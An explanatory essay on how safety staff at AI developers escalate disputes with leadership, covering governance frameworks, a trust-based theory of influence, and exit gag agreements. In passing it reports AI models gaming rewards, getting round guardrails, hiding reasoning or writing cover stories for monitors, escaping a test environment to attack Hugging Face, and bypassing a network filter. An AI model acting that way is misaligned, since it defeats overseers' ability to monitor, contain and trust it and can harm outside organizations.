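# How AI safety staff escalate disagreements with their employer

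## Who disagrees with whom inside an AI developer, and about what

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models, sell access to them, and employ people to find out how those models could do serious harm. Sometimes these employees conclude that their employer is taking too much risk. They may then escalate the disagreement by taking it to a higher authority or a wider audience, or by returning to the same managers with more leverage. How an escalation goes depends a good deal on what the disagreement is about and who has the right to settle it.

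### Staff and leadership

Safety staff do several jobs. Alignment researchers study how to make a model follow the intentions of the people who use and oversee it. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Security staff guard the models against theft and the company's systems against intruders, and policy staff deal with lawmakers. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) also described teams that write the usage rules, monitor how models behave after public release, and share what they learn with the other safety teams.

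Employees outside safety teams can also object. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenge executives and would be hard for the companies to replace. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson agreed that OpenAI has "a lot of debate" internally, but attributed its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders have little way of telling how much each contributed.

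Leadership means the people whose decisions bind the company: executives, the board, and the safety committees they appoint. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, requires automated tests of every covered model before launch. The results go to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone he designates, who decides. That person can accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards, and can decide without the group's participation (OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster"). Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms.

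The board and its Safety and Security Committee sit above the chief executive, and the board may reverse a decision. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, chairs the committee, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer sits on it. The committee therefore has some distance from Altman, whose decisions it reviews, while the advisory group has much less. These arrangements date from April 2025 and may have changed since. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

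People also dispute where evaluators belong in the organization. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had handed the work to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the company's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still exists and that the research leaders for each area of risk all report to the head of safety. Neither side disputes that different senior people are now responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. An analyst who works beside the engineers may understand the model better, and a central team's warnings can end up being ignored. The drawback of dividing the work is that perhaps nobody sees all the risks together. For an evaluator who disagrees, it matters a good deal whether her manager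 is also responsible for the launch date.

### What each side knows

In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that technical staff are closest to the technology and therefore know which fixes would help and which would backfire. This seems right, and it applies especially to tests. Evaluators know details that summaries rarely include, such as which lines of attack nobody had time to try, or how close the result came to the threshold. OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. The strength of a reassuring result therefore depends on how hard evaluators tried to get a worrying one, and they know best how hard they tried.

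Leadership has information of its own. It controls the budgets, and one investor estimates that training a single model costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It may also know what a competitor is about to release, what the lawyers have advised, or what the company has told a government. Some of this bears directly on risk. OpenAI's advisory group considers the danger that other companies' models already pose, and the company reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI says it will do this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

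OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. This does not entitle them to the chief executive's reasons if he goes against the recommendation. An evaluator who is right that leadership has misread a test can therefore still be wrong about the decision as a whole, and has no easy way to find out.

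### Four kinds of dispute

If a company hides a safety incident that it must by law report to a regulator, an employee who objects is alleging that the company broke a rule or law. New statutes have created more grounds for such allegations. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework provides for reporting certain incidents to the authorities by a deadline, and lists "employee escalation" as one way an incident may come to light.

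A company can also break its own commitments. OpenAI promises to test every covered model before launch, so an untested launch would break that promise whatever the tests would have shown. OpenAI offers its governance framework as the document that the California act calls for, so a departure from it could raise a legal question as well as one of good faith. The company's two frameworks also set very different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The governance framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An employee who fears an accident that would kill two hundred people can cite the governance framework, but has a much weaker case under the Preparedness Framework.

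In a dispute over a judgement about risk, both sides may accept the rules and the test results but disagree about whether the remaining danger is small enough. Much of the important wording in the rules calls for this kind of judgement. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a finding that a model has crossed a threshold reflects "holistic judgment". Some apparent commitments also depend on such judgements. OpenAI has promised, in a statement on AI policy, to slow or stop work when going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. An employee and an executive may agree that the company should keep that promise but disagree about whether a particular risk is unacceptable.

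Some objections go further, to the company's whole direction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). According to PBS, he believed that both care more about beating their competitors than about safety. Testing a particular model for longer would not resolve that objection. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, made a narrower complaint when he left in May 2024. He accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). His complaint was about priorities, which a company could in principle change without giving up its aims.

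### Why procedures for misconduct fit only some of these

In a procedure built for misconduct, someone reports what happened, an investigator compares it with a standard, and the company corrects any conduct that falls short. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, any employee can report a potential violation, and the company investigates and takes "proportional corrective action" if it substantiates the report. This is the right sort of procedure for a broken law or a broken commitment, at least on paper.

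When a staff member reports that a risk is too high, the investigator asks whether the chief executive was entitled to accept the remaining risk. The framework gives him that power, so the report fails without anyone having to decide whether the risk was in fact too high. An objection to the company's direction is even harder to uphold. OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the framework starts from a commitment to pursue that mission by safely developing and deploying highly capable AI. An objector may share the mission and still reject this way of pursuing it, but the framework takes the commitment as given and offers no standard by which an investigator could find it wrong.

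The companies' position has some merit, because somebody has to decide under uncertainty and competent people will often differ. If one evaluator could block a launch by filing a report, the most cautious person on the staff would set policy for everyone. OpenAI's procedure also covers more than violations. Employees may raise concerns about how the company implements the framework, and the board may reverse a decision that broke no rule. Still, both options depend on leadership's willingness to reconsider, because no finding of fact forces it to.

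This gives employees a reason to recast their complaints as procedural ones. Someone who thinks a launch is too dangerous will look for a skipped step, because a skipped step gets investigated. Sometimes that will work, but sometimes the company will complete the missing step, close the file and launch without ever considering whether the launch is too dangerous.

### The disputes of November 2026

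Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. One debate is about whether the companies should stop selling future frontier models and keep them for internal use, and the other is about whether to train new models at all.

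The technical worry behind both has two parts. The first concerns reinforcement learning, a part of training in which a model works by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning those rewards by cheating, which can include getting round safety guardrails. The second is that developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others doubt it and want training to stop. Several employees also complained that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are, and staff with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

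An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) to improve security.

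Anthropic's reply is a good argument against the proposal to keep strong models in-house. The models that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, in July 2026 were unreleased and had escaped from an OpenAI test environment. OpenAI also seems to accept that models can be dangerous before release, since its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. But the reply doesn't counter the proposal to stop training. If anything, it supports that proposal, since a model that is dangerous inside the company is dangerous from the moment it exists. The fear about profits is about the company's motives, which no spokesperson's statement could settle.

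The companies' conduct is better evidence, but it is mixed. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, and that it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a week before the Axios story. Neither company had announced a general halt.

Two dozen anonymous sources are enough to establish that these arguments are happening, but not what share of the staff takes each side. The sides also don't divide neatly into staff and leadership. Altman publicly praised his own chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An employee can agree with everything leadership publishes about pace and still think an upcoming launch is a mistake.

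### An invented case, and the words for what an employee can do

In an invented case, an evaluator at an AI developer is about to test whether a new model could help someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. She learns that her managers have cut the test from the planned four weeks to one and kept the launch date, but nobody has told her why.

It is not obvious which kind of dispute this is. If the company had assured a regulator that the test would take four weeks, she might be able to report a broken rule. If it had said so publicly, she might be able to report a broken commitment. Under a policy worded like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, there may be no breach of either kind, because that policy requires testing before launch but sets no minimum length. Her objection would then be a judgement about risk. One week leaves less time to draw out what the model can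 do, so a finding of no danger is weaker evidence that the model is safe. She may also not know all the relevant facts. An outside laboratory could have already run a similar test, or leadership may have decided to assume the worst and apply the stricter safeguards anyway, as OpenAI reports having done with models it could not rule out as dangerous.

Persuasion means changing what leadership believes or wants without adding advantages or disadvantages. The evaluator might write a page showing what the one-week version would miss. Inducement means offering leadership an advantage in return for a decision. She might offer to take on the launch team's overdue safety paperwork if she gets her three weeks back. Sanction, which the sociologist William Gamson called "constraint", means imposing or threatening a disadvantage if leadership does not change course. She might announce that she will resign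 if the launch goes ahead. Persuasion and sanction can be hard to tell apart. A warning that a rushed launch will end in scandal is persuasion if the scandal would come anyway, and a sanction if she intends to bring it about. An open letter can also be either one, including the petition for "pacing the frontier" that, by Curi's count, more than 1,000 AI company employees backed.

Other terms describe whom she tells and whether she has permission. Internal dissent is voicing disagreement with a company decision to people inside the company, as she does when she objects to her manager. Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger at one's organisation to someone who can act on it, inside or outside. If she tells the board's safety committee that the shortened test leaves the public in danger, she is doing both. Leaking is passing confidential information to outsiders without permission,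 whatever the motive. Sending the test plan to a journalist would be leaking and might also be whistleblowing, while telling a friend at a rival company the launch date would only be leaking. Some of the people who spoke to Mills were presumably leaking in this sense.

An employer and its employees may describe the same dispute differently. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" on which the safety of its systems depends. Curi read the dismissals as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate. But a company can sincerely welcome dissent and still dismiss people for the reason OpenAI gave.

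## How trust in leadership guides the choice of means

The evaluator whose test was shortened can argue with her managers, offer them something or threaten them. In *Power and Discontent* (1968), the American sociologist William Gamson proposed that people choose among these means according to how much they trust the decision-maker. He wrote mainly about citizens and governments, so his theory needs some adjustment to fit a company. It is still a natural place to start because Gamson gives a reason for each choice, and an employee can check whether that reason applies to her.

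### Gamson's theory

Gamson begins by distinguishing authorities, who make decisions that bind everyone in a social system, from potential partisans, the people those decisions affect. Partisans try to influence the authorities, who try to keep those efforts within bounds. The same person can hold both roles. The head of a safety team has authority over how her team runs its tests, but she is a partisan when the chief executive decides on a launch.

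Gamson treats trust as a group's estimate of what the authorities will do if left alone. A confident group expects them to deliver what it wants without any effort from the group, as if they were its agents. A neutral group expects neither favour nor hostility, so it thinks it will win some decisions and lose others. An alienated group expects to lose because it thinks the authorities are either biased against it or incompetent.

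He predicts that confident groups will mostly use persuasion. If the authorities already want what the group wants, they can lack only information or a good argument, which the group can easily supply. An inducement would reward them for something they would do anyway, and a threat could damage the goodwill that the group relies on.

Neutral groups should lean towards inducements. The authorities have no particular wish to help them and are also hearing from everyone else, so they may listen to a good argument and then do nothing. An offer gives the authorities a reason of their own to act. Threats are risky here too, since they could make indifferent authorities hostile.

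An alienated group will probably turn to sanctions. It doesn't expect leaders to listen sympathetically to its arguments, and it can't rely on them to keep their side of a bargain. It also thinks it has very little goodwill to lose.

On this theory, the evaluator's choice depends on why she thinks her managers shortened the test. If they overestimated how much one week can show, a page of explanation may be enough. If they care about the test and the launch date about equally, her offer to take on the overdue paperwork might persuade them to run the full test. But if they shortened the test so that it would miss a bad result, there is no point in explaining to them what it would miss.

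Gamson's predictions are about what groups tend to do when their members share interests and feel that they belong together. A single employee may be braver or more timid than you would expect from her level of trust.

### Evidence from riots, surveys and students

Researchers have mostly tested a different idea of Gamson's, usually called the Gamson hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people who distrust the government but feel able to influence it (a feeling called efficacy) are the most likely to protest, because they think influence is both possible and necessary. It doesn't cover when people will offer inducements.

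*Political Competence, Political Trust, and Action Orientations of University Students* (Abravanel and Busch, 1975) predicts how people will act based on their trust in government and their efficacy, meaning their belief that they can influence it. People low in both become indifferent spectators. Those who trust the government but doubt their own influence are loyal and rather passive, while those high in both take part in politics by conventional means. People with high efficacy and low trust have a readiness to act that Abravanel and Busch call "highly volatile". They expected this to be common at universities, where many people feel competent and many distrust the government. AI safety teams may be similar, since their members are educated and in some cases hard to replace.

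Jeffrey Paige studied black residents of Newark, New Jersey, after the riots of 1967. According to Abravanel and Busch, he found that residents with low trust were no more likely than others to have taken part. A pattern appeared only when he looked at trust and efficacy together. Residents with high efficacy and low trust were the most likely to have rioted, those with high efficacy and medium trust were the most likely to have joined conventional civil rights activities, and those high in both were the most likely to have done no more than vote. This comes close to Gamson's three levels, with a different form of action at each. However, Paige measured efficacy by a question about political information, which is a rather indirect measure of whether people feel able to change anything.

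Other results are less clear. Richard Cole analysed a national sample from 1970 and found that trust and efficacy went together quite strongly (a gamma of 0.55, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). His model, which included both, explained sympathy for unconventional tactics less well than he had expected. In *Political Trust and Racial Ideology* (1970), Aberbach and Walker found weaker associations between trust and the sense of competence in Detroit, 0.40 among black residents and 0.32 among white residents. If feeling influential and trusting the government tend to go together, people who feel influential but distrust the government are probably a minority in most populations.

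*Putting out Fire with Gasoline* (2013), a later test, used an online survey to compare "Dissidents", who are high in efficacy and low in trust, with "Assureds", who are high in both. Dissidents were more likely to protest against the government and favoured talk radio and political blogs, while Assureds were more likely to engage in conventional politics and relied on mainstream sources. The sample was roughly 1,900, judging by the 17 respondents, or 0.9 per cent, who did not give an e-mail address. The researchers advertised the survey on blogs, political websites and social media groups, so the sample presumably included many people with an unusual interest in politics. They also measured trust on a scale from 3 to 15 and dropped everyone who scored 8, 9 or 10, to separate the high group clearly from the low one. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the people Gamson would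 call neutral.

Nilson and Nilson (1980), in *Trust in Elites and Protest Orientation*, objected that researchers had asked only about trust in the authorities, and not about trust in the leaders who challenge them. Using a 1973 survey of 344 adults in Madison, Wisconsin, they found that the difference between the two kinds of trust predicted attitudes to protest better than the usual measures did. The survey measured whether people approved of protest, not whether they took part in it.

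The objection matters for AI developers because an employee who gives up on leadership still has to decide whom to trust instead. That might be a colleague organizing an open letter, a regulator, a journalist or a rival company. If she trusts none of them, she may just resign quietly, even if she deeply distrusts her employer (the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice"). An employee with moderate trust in leadership might still go to a regulator because she trusts the regulator more.

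Together, these studies support the idea that distrust leads to pressure mainly among people who think pressure will work. They contain almost nothing about inducements, and none of them covers employees.

### The kinds of power that safety staff hold

Distrust may make an employee want to impose a sanction, but she also needs the means to do it. *The Bases of Social Power* (French and Raven, 1959) defines one person's power over another as the most influence he could exert, and influence as power in use. It lists five bases of power: reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise and reference, which a person has when others admire or identify with him. Raven added a sixth, information, in 1965.

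| Base of power | What safety staff have of it | Does the effect depend on keeping watch? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Test results, and knowledge of what the tests missed | No |
| Expertise | Leadership's belief that they judge risks well | No |
| Reference | Respect among other researchers, and sometimes among the public | No |
| Legitimacy | A right to report concerns, rarely a right to decide | No |
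| Reward | Extra work, cooperation, public praise for a good decision | Yes |
| Coercion | Refusing work, resigning, publicity | Yes |

Safety staff's strongest sources of influence are information and expertise, which are easy to confuse. An executive persuaded by information is convinced by the argument itself, and would stay convinced even if he forgot who had made it. Influence through expertise is easier to lose because he accepts a conclusion based on who reached it. If he comes to suspect that an evaluator wants to stop every launch, he may discount her next warning however good her evidence is.

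The last column gives a practical reason to try persuasion first, whatever the level of trust. A manager who restores the four-week test because he understands what a one-week test would miss will probably schedule four weeks next time, while one who restores it because the evaluator threatened to resign has a reason to cut it again after she leaves.

Using power can also push someone in the opposite direction from the one intended, which French and Raven call "negative control." For example, a chief executive who might have quietly delayed a launch may refuse if staff issue an ultimatum, because delaying would then look like surrender.

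### Distrust, leverage and threats

Sanctions may come before distrust, rather than after it as Gamson proposed. An employee who threatens to resign without changing the decision will probably trust leadership less afterwards, and a survey taken then would show her to be both distrustful and willing to use pressure. The Newark study has this problem because Paige interviewed people after the riots, and their treatment by the police or the city during the riots could have lowered their trust.

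Aberbach and Walker found in their Detroit data that people's political experiences and expectations helped predict trust, even after they allowed for background and trust in other people. Together with the other factors they measured, these accounted for about a quarter of the variation in trust. This gives some support to the idea that trust depends partly on how the authorities have treated people, or how people expect to be treated. To find out whether distrust among safety staff comes before a dispute or results from it, someone would have to interview the same employees before and after one. The influence could run in both directions. An employee might argue with leadership, lose trust when they brush her off, and only then consider a threat.

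Leverage, rather than trust, could explain which means employees choose. Most employees can't stop a launch, and an employee with nothing to threaten will use persuasion whether or not she trusts leadership. The public cases don't show which explanation is right. Leike and Coxon both distrusted their employers' priorities and criticized them openly on leaving, as Gamson would predict. But Leike had led a prominent team, and reporters cover resignations by people in such positions. An equally distrustful junior analyst might have said the same things to her manager without ever appearing in the news.

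A better test would look at whether people with leverage, such as the elite researchers Curi describes, use it. If they mostly argue instead, they might trust leadership, or they might equally have no need to threaten to leave because everyone knows they could. Lack of leverage probably explains why junior staff rely on persuasion, and trust may matter more among those with a real choice. Even junior staff have one sanction, though, since anyone can talk to a reporter.

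It can also be rational to threaten people one trusts. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her managers will restore the test unprompted or turn out to have a good reason for cutting it. Suppose also that a written argument would reverse a fifth of the remaining bad decisions, and a threat to resign would reverse half of them. The argument then prevents a bad launch in 2 cases out of 100, and the threat in 5. In symbols, let *p* be her trust, *a* and *s* the chances that an argument or a sanction reverses a bad decision, *H* the harm from a bad decision, and *C* the extra cost of the sanction. She does better to threaten when

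(1 − *p*)(*s* − *a*)*H* > *C*.

Here the left side is 3 per cent of *H*. *C* includes the loss of her managers' goodwill, her influence over later launches and possibly her job. That is too much to lose if the worst outcome is a rude chatbot, but perhaps not if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Higher trust makes the left side smaller and probably makes *C* larger, because she has more goodwill to lose. Gamson is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but very large stakes can outweigh quite a lot of trust.

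A threat to resign may even help an executive who agrees with the staff's demand. If he wants to delay a launch and his investors don't, he can tell them that half the safety team would leave if it went ahead.

### How to judge whether leadership deserves trust

An employee can trust her company's leaders more or less than their trustworthiness warrants. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) puts keeping promises first in her account of a trustworthy government, and argues that trustworthiness does much to explain when and why citizens comply with a government's demands. An employee judging whether her company's leaders are trustworthy could also start with their promises, partly because many of them are in writing.

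1. List what leadership has promised on the subject in dispute, with dates. For each promise, note whether leadership kept it, changed it openly before it came due, changed it once keeping it became expensive, or simply broke it. OpenAI's unmet promise of computing power for alignment research belongs with the broken ones.
2. Read the reasons leadership gave for each change. If a reason was already true when leadership made the promise, ask why it did not count then.
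3. Look for costs that leadership accepted when it had a choice. A delay that nobody demanded is better evidence than one that followed a public accident.
4. Decide whether any failure came from unwillingness, inability or bad judgement, and then estimate what leadership would do about the present dispute if nobody pressed it.

The choice of means depends partly on why executives haven't acted. A threat can move executives who are unwilling to act, but it does little if they are unable to. Executives who have misjudged the evidence may need only a better explanation.

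It also helps to judge leadership's trustworthiness one area at a time. An employee can reasonably trust her company to report incidents and distrust its launch dates. Aberbach and Walker summarize Gamson's conditions that keep distrust of one decision from becoming distrust of everything: people break large issues into smaller ones, authorities present decisions as one-offs, and groups with different aims share members. But managers also benefit when an employee treats every decision as a one-off, because she then doesn't see a run of small disappointments as a pattern. Keeping a dated list of them helps her notice one.

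### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A complete rewrite of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

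Anthropic's reason was that if it stopped alone while less careful developers carried on, it would lose ground to them and the world might be no safer. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company does much less good if its customers and researchers move to a rival with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic does fairly well for openness on the first step of the checklist, since it announced the change rather than leaving in place a pledge it no longer meant to keep. It does worse on the second. Competitors existed when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to pause is most useful when a competitor is close behind, because the temptation to carry on is strongest then. Anthropic could answer that it had hoped other developers or governments would adopt similar limits and that too few did. That would be a real change in circumstances, though a foreseeable one. The rewrite counts slightly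 against the company on the third step, since it removed a possible sacrifice and added none.

Whether this should lower an employee's trust depends on what she means by trust. She may think Anthropic's executives are as honest as before, and even that they rewrote the policy because they are honest. In Gamson's sense, her trust should still fall if she wants the company to pause even when a rival is close behind, because leadership has told her the company won't. Threatening to resign over this would make sense if she thought the executives were using competition as an excuse. If she believes they would gladly stop along with everyone else, she would do better to try to get the others to stop, and the executives might help her.

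### Pauses and withheld releases

Anthropic paused some of its work within about six months of dropping its pledge. At the end of August 2026, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause is less impressive as a voluntary sacrifice because the company had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. But it shows that a company can reject a general duty to pause and still stop a particular activity. An employee who wants a limited halt may therefore have a better chance of persuading leadership than the rewritten policy suggests.

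OpenAI's pauses were larger. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it suspended deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Then on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause with other incidents over the summer, in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI made these costly decisions after something had gone wrong, so they are decent evidence that leadership will respond to an accident. The second pause also raises a question about competence, because it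 came less than a month after the company had lifted the first restrictions.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that leadership is willing to act on a safety problem. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The company acted on a test result, without an accident involving that model, although it was already under heavy public scrutiny. How much trust the decision earns depends partly on the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model stays within its permissions, leadership accepted a delay and used it to fix the problem. OpenAI employees can check this by asking for a summary of the test results.

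## What confidentiality and non-disparagement terms forbid

An employee usually can't show a summary of her company's test results to anyone outside the company. She agreed to that when she joined, and she may have agreed to further restrictions then or when she left. These agreements hardly affect what she can say to her managers. They matter once she has given up on persuading them, when it is too late to negotiate the wording.

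### How to read the papers

Under a confidentiality agreement, or NDA, an employee promises not to reveal non-public facts she learns through her work, such as test results, model designs, launch dates and weak points in the company's security. This includes facts that flatter the company. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if everything in the criticism is true and already public.

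If the evaluator in the invented case tells a reporter that her managers cut the biology test from four weeks to one, she has broken her NDA. If she just says that the company takes too many risks, she has revealed nothing confidential, so the company could object only under a non-disparagement clause. An employee who has signed both can't report what she saw or criticize it.

The two kinds of promise also differ in how long they last. An NDA often lasts for as long as the information stays secret, which is fairly reasonable. A duty to keep a launch date secret, for example, would end at the launch. A non-disparagement clause with no end date lasts for life. Someone who left in 2024 still could not criticize, in 2044, executives she had never met or models that nobody had thought of when she signed.

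Some agreements also forbid the employee to disclose that the agreement exists. This is harmful because outsiders then assume she is silent because she has no complaints. She also can't easily discuss the agreement with former colleagues or explain to a journalist why she won't comment.

Finally, an employee should check what the company gives her in return for agreeing to the terms. In English and American law, a promise generally binds only if the other side offers something for it, which lawyers call consideration. For papers signed on joining, the job is usually enough. When she leaves, it is typically severance pay, which she can turn down if she doesn't want the terms. She should check that the company is offering something extra, not pay or shares she has already earned. She should also check whether the papers she signs on joining require her to sign another document when she leaves,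 because she may not see that document for years.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity. The papers staff signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within sixty days or lose their units, including vested (already earned) ones. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader might not have been alarmed. But the release OpenAI gave departing staff was a long contract that also contained confidentiality and non-disparagement terms.

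Vox, an American news site, revealed those terms on 17 May 2024. They barred former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. In two cases Vox later examined, former employees had seven days to sign, and OpenAI pushed back when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

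Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted leadership to handle very capable AI responsibly. He refused to sign OpenAI's confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, which put his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that equity at nearly $2 million. Refusing left him free to say publicly what OpenAI had asked of him, which a colleague who had signed could not safely do. The confidentiality term therefore helped keep the agreement secret until someone was willing to risk their equity by refusing to sign.

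OpenAI's leadership backed down within a week. On 18 May Altman apologized, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company papers that made his account harder to believe. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation documents that gave the company holding OpenAI's equity very wide powers to take units back. His signature doesn't prove that he read the passage, since chief executives sign many documents. A letter to departing staff is harder to explain away, because it stated the sixty-day condition plainly above the signature of Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. According to Vox, Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

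On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* quotes the company's promise to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore says that most former employees were released, but not all.

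OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's units may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because an employee who signs under threat of losing her units gives the company no reason to cancel them.

### The complaint to the SEC

The reversal dealt with criticism and equity, but it didn't settle whether the earlier agreements had been lawful. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. The lawyers represented "one or more" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, so the number of complainants is unknown. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports that they alleged OpenAI had made employees waive federal rights,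 including the right to a reward for reporting wrongdoing. The lawyers also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already changed its exit papers. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, was not satisfied and asked Altman for the new wording, the number of times employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities, and the answers they got. He was right to ask for these, since a company can announce a change of policy without changing every form. The complaint remains an allegation and does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

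Nothing public suggests that OpenAI has since withdrawn its promises of May 2024. A person who leaves now should therefore find no non-disparagement clause in the standard papers, though an individual settlement may still contain one. Her NDA still applies, and OpenAI has dismissed people over confidentiality. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026, denies sharing any company secrets. He says in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

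### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024 a user of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, said that Anthropic had used similar terms and kept them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that some past severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He wrote that the company had been removing these terms since June, that anyone who had signed them could say so, and that the company would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns.

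Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's because they were in severance agreements, which offer additional money and which an employee can refuse without losing what she has already earned. Still, Anthropic recognized that the terms conflicted with its mission only after the OpenAI scandal had prompted others to review their own agreements.

Later that year Anthropic added a rule to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause could stop someone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. This was a better remedy than a forum comment, because a published policy applies to people who never read the forum. But the company has since rewritten the policy, so an employee should check the current version and her own agreement.

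### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's clause came to light because of a dispute about military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). On 21 October 2026 she told the BBC that in principle she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life, but she then criticized it.

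Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just resigned, posted the clause the same day, from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he complained that the clause had no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer cannot legally punish a worker for making. He had raised this internally in a formal protected disclosure in September, and nothing changed.

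Current employees in Britain then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many had signed it as a condition of employment. This is harder to refuse than a term in a severance offer, because refusing means turning down the job. Dozens of staff discussed the clause on an internal platform, where some posted an emoji that read "1984". Two of them spoke anonymously to the Washington Post.

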